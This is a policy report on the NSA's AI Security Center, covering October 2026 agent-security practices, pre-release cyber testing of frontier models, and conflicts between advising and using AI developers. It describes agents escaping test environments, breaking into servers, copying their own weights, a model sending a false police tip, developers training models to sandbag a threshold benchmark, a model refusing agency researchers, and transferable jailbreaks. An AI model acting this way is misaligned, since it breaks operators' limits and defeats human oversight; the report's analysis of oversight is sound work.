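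The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. For example, it is a control incident if a developer tells an agent to find flaws in a test server and the agent breaks into another company's server to look for the answers. It is not a control incident if the agent breaks in because an attacker has hidden an instruction in a web page, since the agencies count the attacker's instruction as an instruction. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, such as by making an unauthorized payment.

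A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. For example, an agent might find an unguarded route to the internet but finish its task without using it.

### The request for reports

Under the ninth practice, "Notify Government", a developer should first meet its legal duties, including any to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. According to the National Law Review, the agencies then ask it to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it broke into. Under the neighboring practices, developers should also notify the owners of affected systems and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as they can.

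The request reverses the usual flow of information between the NSA and companies. When a developer's agent misbehaves during a test, nearly all the evidence is in the developer's records, and signals intelligence is unlikely to add much. But the agencies can compare reports from competitors that would not normally share their failures with each other. If three laboratories report that agents escaped through the same flaw in a widely used program, the center could warn a fourth.

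A developer has reasons to hesitate before volunteering an account of an incident. The National Law Review notes that the agencies don't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to plan for this before they investigate an incident. It also predicts that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A frank account of a near-miss that harmed nobody could therefore become evidence against the company that shared it.

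The NSA (2026) may have made underreporting a little more likely by describing control incidents in its 20 October announcement as significant actions with "real-world impacts". The definition in the document is broader and includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that read only the announcement might not report an agent that broke its rules but stayed in the test environment, although the agencies want that kind of early warning.

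Developers may also take months to detect or disclose an incident. According to TechRadar, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not discover it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there by its agents. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, but the deadline would not help with incidents the supplier had not detected.

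Mitiga's co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for AI developers and neglected the victims, none of which was training or testing an agent when it was hit. The objection is partly fair. The agencies do tell developers to notify affected parties and give outsiders a way to report problems, but a company whose server an agent has entered needs advice on its own logs and passwords. Mitiga has a commercial interest in companies needing that advice.

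### From deployers to developers

The center's own guidance has moved toward the companies that build AI. Its April 2024 guidance was mainly for organizations that run someone else's model, while the October 2026 practices, which it helped write, are for those that train and test the most capable models. The change is less clear across the whole series because the November 2023 guidelines already addressed developers. But those guidelines were for anyone who builds an AI system, including small companies, whereas only a few organizations train the kind of agents that the October practices cover.

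The October practices are mostly meant to protect other people from a developer's agents, while the 2024 guidance helps organizations such as hospitals protect their models from intruders. Because foreign hackers are not their main subject, the practices are probably not the guidance on theft by foreign states that Congress ordered in December 2025. They would still help somewhat against theft, since preventing an agent from copying its own weights out of a laboratory closes one route a spy could use.

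The NSA urged all organizations that use AI to adopt the October practices, but called them "particularly crucial" for its traditional audience of network defenders and people who protect national security systems. A military supplier that uses a chatbot to draft letters could apply little of this guidance. The recommendation seems to reflect the center's official scope, which is still government systems and military suppliers.

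NIST will likely lead much of the next work for developers. It plans to revise its main incident response guide, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or are misused, and to set up a group where organizations can share lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is also exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

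## What part does the NSA play in testing frontier models before release?

The NSA helps run a federal program that tests how well new AI models can hack, and its director decides how capable a model must be to need special handling. President Trump gave the agency this role in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Developers do not have to take part. The government finished the program's rules in August 2026 but was still refusing to release them in late October, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the NSA has tested. No public document puts the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in charge of the testing.

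### What the order sets up

One reason for the order was Anthropic's Mythos model. The company warned in April 2026 that the model was good at finding flaws in software. An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model. Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, and the final version allows 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

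In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers for sharing those models with the government.

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. One task might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The government's tasks are secret, but a White House official said the program would check whether models can identify vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* (2026). The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

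A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The NSA director decides which models qualify. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials, but he does not need their agreement.

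The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. Read strictly, the sentence refers to where the threshold lies, and a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators think the director decides both, which is the more natural reading because the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

Under the framework, a developer can:

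- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The partners might be power companies or banks, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public release may come much later.

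The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limit on use could matter to a developer that is willing to let the NSA test its model but not use it for other work. Trump did not say what counts as appropriate. His order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer whose weights leaked from a government server would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

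Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order as their authority to demand a license, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic ten days later.

### One model's path through the process

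Suppose an American developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. If it followed the order, the process might go like this, although the unpublished framework could add steps or change them:

1. In March the developer asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. This is voluntary.
2. Government testers run the classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides that the model is above the threshold. The developer has no vote. Officials share the assessment with it "as appropriate", which could mean detailed scores or little more than a yes.
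3. On 1 April the developer gives the government fuller access. This is voluntary, and the developer can offer fewer than 30 days.
4. The developer and the government agree on which banks and utilities will get the model early. This is also voluntary.
5. The partners receive the model on 1 May and have a month to look for flaws in their systems.
6. The developer releases the model to the public on 1 June. The order does not require anyone's approval.

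The order does not explain how the government can benchmark a model in March when the 30 days of access start in April. Presumably the developer provides limited access first or submits the results of its own tests.

The government could use a service that the developer hosts or run the model in an environment the government controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). If the developer hosts the model, the weights stay on its servers, but its engineers might see the testers' questions and learn what the classified tasks are. The NSA could keep the tasks secret by running its own copy, but spies would then have a second set of weights to steal. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

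Suppose that on 20 April the testers conclude that the model can break into a type of controller used in water plants. The developer thinks they have exaggerated, and the two sides have ten days to settle the matter. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is enough to agree on how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, let alone to distribute the fix. But the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls the cut from 90 days to 30 probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

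If the two sides haven't agreed by the end of the 30 days, the developer can apparently release the model anyway. It might hesitate, because the government has other ways to pressure it.

### CAISI and the interagency taskforce

The Commerce Department's CAISI tested unreleased models before the NSA did. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. All of these agreements are voluntary.

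CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. The total does not show how many concerned hacking or how thorough they were. Developers often supply versions with weaker safety guardrails so that testers can find out what a model can do, including tasks the usual guardrails would block. CAISI also studies models after release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

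The NSA had a part in this work before Trump's order. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. Experts from several agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's laboratories, were to jointly test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks. The government has published very little about the NSA's contribution.

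CAISI therefore covers a wider range of dangers than the program under the order, but both cover hacking. A developer might have to give the same model to two groups of testers, who could disagree about it. Only the NSA director can designate it a covered frontier model. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role, although NIST has far more published experience with this kind of test.

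CAISI also has few resources. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent head for months, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, and that the new agreements might help.

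The NSA shares responsibility with CISA and the Treasury under the order, but in practice it may have more influence over the testing than that implies. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. The NSA largely escaped the cuts, though it lost leaders in 2025 in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

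### Whether the center has a role

The order mentions the NSA director several times but never the center. In 2024, President Biden told the center to prepare classified tests of this kind. Trump withdrew that instruction three days after signing his order.

The Congressional Research Service says the partnerships with AI companies in Trump's replacement memorandum support the goals of the June order and could include joint testing. No other public source comes closer to giving the center a role in testing models. But that testing could be an exercise to see whether hackers can steal a model, rather than a benchmark of how well the model can hack.

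The October 2026 practices request voluntary incident reports, which give the center a second, smaller connection to testing. The center could learn a good deal about unreleased models from these reports, but they would describe the developers' tests, not the center's own.

The center's staff may also help to write or run the classified benchmark, since they are the NSA's specialists in AI security. Their place within the agency could change, however. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was unclear in September what the reorganization would mean for the CCC.

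### What happened before the framework was ready

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Brennan Center, the department used its power over exports of sensitive technology, apparently after another company warned that adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order in practice removed both models from public access.

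Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was trying to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

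Both cases predate the framework, and neither account describes a role for the NSA. They still matter to the testing program because every developer deciding whether to volunteer would have seen them.

In July the government also launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies report software vulnerabilities, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The June order had called for such a clearinghouse and required the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming it. The clearinghouse could be useful for deciding which flaws to repair first if a model under test discovered many at once.

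### The August framework and what followed

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

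Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that the program would not cover open-weight models, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies expected to attend.

On 27 August, NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking "a key role" in the testing program. Kosiba said the NSA was talking to several developers about carrying out the president's directive. He did not name them, say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, or confirm that the early-access program was running.

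ExecutiveGov reports that Kosiba was also talking about buying and using AI faster, so "access" could mean a subscription to a finished product as well as a chance to test an unfinished one. He was describing what he wanted, and the order gives the NSA no power to make a company provide it.

At least one developer appears to have taken part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that Altman has said OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for testing. His statement does not establish what the testers found or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model.

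In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because the administration wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to a group of US organizations. The institute did test Astra before release. The request suggests that the administration expects to see each important model early, even though the order only invites developers to share them.

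In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices for details of the framework. The suit did not name the NSA, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. The government reached an agreement with the group that month. But in late October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

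In the autumn, a White House office asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. According to América TeVé, critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the change could bring CAISSI more attention and money. If CAISSI and the NSA both end up reporting to the White House on the same models, CAISSI will be less useful as an independent check on the NSA.

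A separate arrangement would bring in private auditors. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. They also agreed to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors might notice dangers that the NSA's hacking tests do not cover, but the companies would choose and pay them, whereas the NSA has no financial interest in a model passing.

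### Does the threshold have to be secret?

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot learn what the threshold is, how the government set it or whether officials apply it consistently. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors any role. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records.

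She acknowledges the best reply, that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. If every task involved office networks, for example, a foreign intelligence service might infer that the testers knew less about factory equipment. Developers could also train a model on the published tasks. The model might then score well without being good at hacking in general, or a developer could teach it to fail just often enough to stay below the threshold.

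This is a good reason to keep the tasks and detailed scores secret, but a much weaker one to withhold the framework, which is unclassified, according to TecnoAndroid. A foreign hacker would gain little from knowing how a developer applies, how long the government keeps a model or who resolves a dispute. A White House spokesperson told reporters only that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", which does not identify any harm from publication.

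Secrecy need not exclude Congress either, since its intelligence committees regularly handle classified material. But the administration would have to brief them, which the order does not require.

The lack of public results matters more because CAISI has also stopped publishing its own. In June, days after the order, the administration reportedly asked it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hickok. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Outside researchers can no longer compare the government's civilian findings with developers' claims, even for models that anyone can use.

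Outside assessors could catch mistakes without exposing the tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody independent would notice an error. She proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff who work on cybersecurity for the government, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

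Liu admits that adding another assessor would take time and money. Time may be the harder problem, because the government has at most 30 days with a covered model. Her proposal would also leave the public relying on one secret process to check another, although that is better than no check.

### Could officials use the choice of partners against a company?

Early access is valuable. A bank that receives a strong hacking model in May can repair its systems before a rival that has to wait until June, and a security company can build a product around the model. The government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so a company left out might never learn why, or that a list of partners existed.

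The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. It also warns that the president could hold back one developer's model while letting a competitor release its own. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused to drop contract terms against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

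The government also has respectable reasons to help choose. The NSA may know that foreign hackers are already inside a utility's network, so that giving the utility a powerful model could also give it to the hackers. A developer could not find this out for itself. The order says that developers and the government "collaborate" on the list, so officials do not formally have sole control of it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

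There is no public case of officials rejecting a partner for political reasons, but that is only mildly reassuring because the lists are secret. Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organization does. A rule favoring companies that run power grids or payment systems would make it harder to add a political ally to the list, and would not reveal how the NSA tests models.

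The partner list matters more if developers don't feel free to ignore the program, and several critics think they aren't free to. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls the arrangement a licensing requirement in all but name, and the Center for American Progress regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implied threat to every other developer. Adam Conner wrote the think tank's article and repeated the argument in Lawfare in October, so the two pieces are not independent support for it. Conner (2026) also asked in the Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

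Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the looser arrangement at a cybersecurity conference, saying that the framework had to be "flexible" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. Allies of the administration have denied that the export controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The launch of GPT-5.6 is the critics' best evidence. OpenAI plainly disliked the limits but accepted them, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the company as acting under pressure. A company may do an unwelcome favor for a large customer without being forced to, but a launch that waits for a "green light" is hard to distinguish from one that needs permission. A small developer with no government contracts might feel freer to refuse, although it is less likely to have a model above the threshold.

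The Congressional Research Service expects developers that participate to benefit from closer security cooperation with defense and civilian agencies, but also to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. The extra exposure may be fairly small for a developer that already shares models with CAISI.

### Does exempting open-weight models leave a gap?

A dangerous open-weight model is harder to deal with than a dangerous closed one because the developer cannot take back published weights and users can remove the safeguards. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is among the Chinese open models that now rival leading American products, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and competes with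 the open ones, but that does not change the fact that published weights cannot be withdrawn.

The exemption probably changes little for Chinese models. Moonshot would be very unlikely to send an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency under a voluntary program. After the release, the NSA or CAISI can download the weights and run any test without asking. Testing after release gives them less warning than early access would, but they were unlikely to get early access anyway. Supporters of open models, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argue that openness helps make AI more secure.

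The exemption is harder to justify for American developers, some of which, including OpenAI, publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones. They might agree to a test before release, when it would be far more useful than afterward. If testers found that a closed model could break into hospital networks, its developer could still restrict it after release, but no one can keep an open-weight model from spreading once it is published.

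## Can the NSA advise AI developers while using their models for intelligence work?

The NSA already publishes security advice for AI developers and, according to press reports, uses Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. There is no public case of the agency using something an AI developer told it in confidence against that developer. Developers still have reason to be careful, because the NSA has kept software flaws secret for its own use before, and few public rules separate its advisers from its hackers.

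### The task force on secret networks

In spring 2026 Gen. Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, announced a joint task force in an internal email. Politico first reported the news, citing three people familiar with the effort, and The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* gives the main details. The task force is to assess how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can run safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. A Cyber Command officer leads it, but most of the technical expertise comes from the center.

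This is the clearest public sign that the center helps the military and the NSA use commercial AI, as well as helping others protect it. Much of that work is probably defensive, such as checking that a model on a secret network cannot leak what it reads. But Politico's summary, in Ground News' *New Pentagon task force races to bring powerful AI tools*, describes the aim as faster adoption of tools "with powerful hacking capabilities". Lt. Gen. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that such tools were becoming essential for both offensive and defensive operations. It is unclear whether the center's specialists help with the offensive work.

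The double purpose predates the task force. In September 2024, Gen. Haugh, then the NSA's director, called the center vital as the agency looked for ways to "leverage, adapt to and protect against" AI, in Clark's paraphrase.

### Mythos at the NSA

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 19 April, was the first report that the NSA was using Mythos. Anthropic had limited an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one of them said that other parts of the Defense Department were too. The sources did not make clear how the NSA was using it, but other organizations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic declined to comment and the NSA did not respond. Reuters repeated the story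 in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* describes the newspaper's sources as "people familiar with the arrangement". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the engineers were there to adapt the model and support its use, and the NSA could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

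Many websites repeated the claim about the engineers, mostly from the same newspaper report. They also differ on how far the NSA had gone, so the more cautious accounts are safer to rely on. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began "exploring" offensive use. SC Media's *Anthropic deploys engineers to NSA to aid Mythos use* calls the exact applications unclear.

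In August, The New York Times cited sources who said the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally, according to *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026). The agency was testing the security of American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official said that giving up Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

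### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was trying to get rid of Anthropic's products at the time. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

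Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California found the first designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second by two votes to one. The main legal difference was that the law in the California case required some hostile intent, while the appeals court read the other law as covering any product that might reasonably prove a risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought both laws required hostile intent.

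Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterward (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

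In practice, the Pentagon has been less consistent than its lawyers. According to Antipov, the Air Force told large contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, then told them a month later to leave everything in place for now. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. On 20 November he said Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud.

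### Could the NSA keep a weakness for its own use?

Suppose a developer tells the center about a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The developer wants to fix the problem, but the NSA might want to try the trick on a Chinese model first. This could work. Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that text designed to defeat some models' safeguards often defeated those of others.

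The NSA has also had to choose between exploiting and reporting flaws in ordinary software. For more than five years it used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post in 2017. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or state hackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA chose instead to report the Windows 10 flaw of January 2020 to Microsoft.

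Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, is a more troubling precedent for the NSA as an adviser. Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read messages encrypted with those keys. NIST approved the method in 2006 with the NSA's support.

The generator uses two fixed, public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* to produce its output and multiplies P by *s* to produce its next internal number. Whoever chose the points could have set P = *d*Q for some number *d* and kept *d* secret. That person could work out the point *s*Q from one output by guessing a few missing bits. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *s*P, which reveals the next internal number and therefore every later output.

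Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, without claiming that anyone knew *d*. In 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST advised people to stop using it. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. The NSA has never publicly confirmed a trapdoor, but its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop the method after the 2007 warning was "regrettable".

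That year the networking company Juniper discovered that intruders had altered the code of its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point Q with one of their own. Somebody else can therefore end up exploiting a weakness of this kind.

Dual_EC is a reason to check the NSA's technical recommendations, but a weaker reason to distrust all its advice. A trapdoor would be hard to hide in the center's published guidance, which tells operators to divide their networks and verify model files. A private recommendation to use a particular program or encryption method would deserve review by an outside expert.

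### How the government decides what to disclose

A government committee decides whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret, under rules called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it, and representatives of about ten departments and agencies weigh the value of fixing it against the value of using it. They are supposed to favor disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw secret. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

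The committee includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which have good reason to want flaws fixed. But the NSA runs its secretariat, and the public learns little about the committee's decisions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government released 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had held back in earlier years. It did not report how many the government kept, so the public cannot calculate what proportion was released.

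The rules also fit AI poorly. They exclude the misuse of features that a device is meant to have, and an official could argue that a cleverly worded question to a chatbot is such misuse. They also let the government withhold information because of a non-disclosure agreement with a company. The agreement that a two-way partner of the CCC signs may stop the NSA from publishing a flaw in a developer's product but not necessarily from using the flaw, so a developer would be wise to ask for a limit on use as well.

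The number of flaws may become a problem too. Some participants in Anthropic's early-access program reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or have been fixed. Most were presumably in the participants' own software, so no government committee needs to consider them. But if NSA staff search widely used software with the same model, they could find far more flaws than a committee can carefully discuss.

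The cryptography warning of December 2026 is the best recent evidence that the NSA does not simply keep what developers tell it to itself. After AI companies disclosed the weaknesses, the agency published instructions to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA could have stayed silent and hoped that foreign governments would keep using the weak methods. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

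Still, the NSA gave up less than it might seem by issuing the warning. Several companies already knew about the weaknesses, and the agency and its partners expected criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI abilities, according to The Paypers. A weakness is less useful for spying if others will soon discover it. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA has not publicly identified the affected systems, so anyone who knows the details may have an advantage until owners replace those systems.

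### Could early access help the NSA's hackers?

A developer that lets the government test an unreleased model may worry that the NSA will also use it to break into foreign networks. The testers would be well placed to tell the agency's hackers which model to use, since the classified benchmark measures how well models hack. In August, after his remark about wanting access to all the models, Deputy Director Kosiba added that "we're going to take advantage of that", DiMolfetta reported. He was talking about buying AI as well as testing it, so the remark does not show that the NSA uses test copies in operations.

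The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is better evidence. If the press reports are right, the agency got the model when the public could not, first used it to check its own systems, and then moved toward offensive use. A worried developer would predict roughly that. But Anthropic chose to give the agency access, and its engineers were there to help. The company has publicly objected to domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but those objections do not cover breaking into a foreign government's network.

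There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a model submitted under the June 2026 order in its operations. But any detailed limits on such use remain unpublished, so a developer that wants to restrict it should write the restrictions into a contract before handing over the model.

### When the adviser is also a customer

The October 2026 practices include a request that developers tell the center when their agents break out of a test environment. The center also supplies experts to the task force that assesses models for secret networks. A developer that reports an escape could reasonably wonder whether the same specialists will consider it when they assess its models. The sums involved are large. In July 2025, four AI companies, including Anthropic, each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho.

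The Anthropic case shows that the government can use what it learns as a customer against a supplier. According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied partly on two earlier incidents: Claude refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic said that an operation the department was considering would break its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the problem with refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court still relied on them. There is no sign that the center supplied this evidence, or that Anthropic had offered it while seeking security advice. A lawyer at another developer might still advise engineers to say less.

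Buying models could also make the NSA's advice too lenient. An agency that badly wants a model has a motive to play down its faults or accept weak security at the company that makes it. Outsiders would have difficulty noticing this because the advice is private.

The NSA does not fully control its relationship with AI developers. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). A developer on good terms with the center may still have a dispute with another part of the government.

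### Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board

People move between the NSA and AI companies as well. Gen. Nakasone, who announced the center in September 2023, retired in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which advises on the company's main safety decisions. OpenAI said he would help it understand how AI can strengthen cybersecurity.

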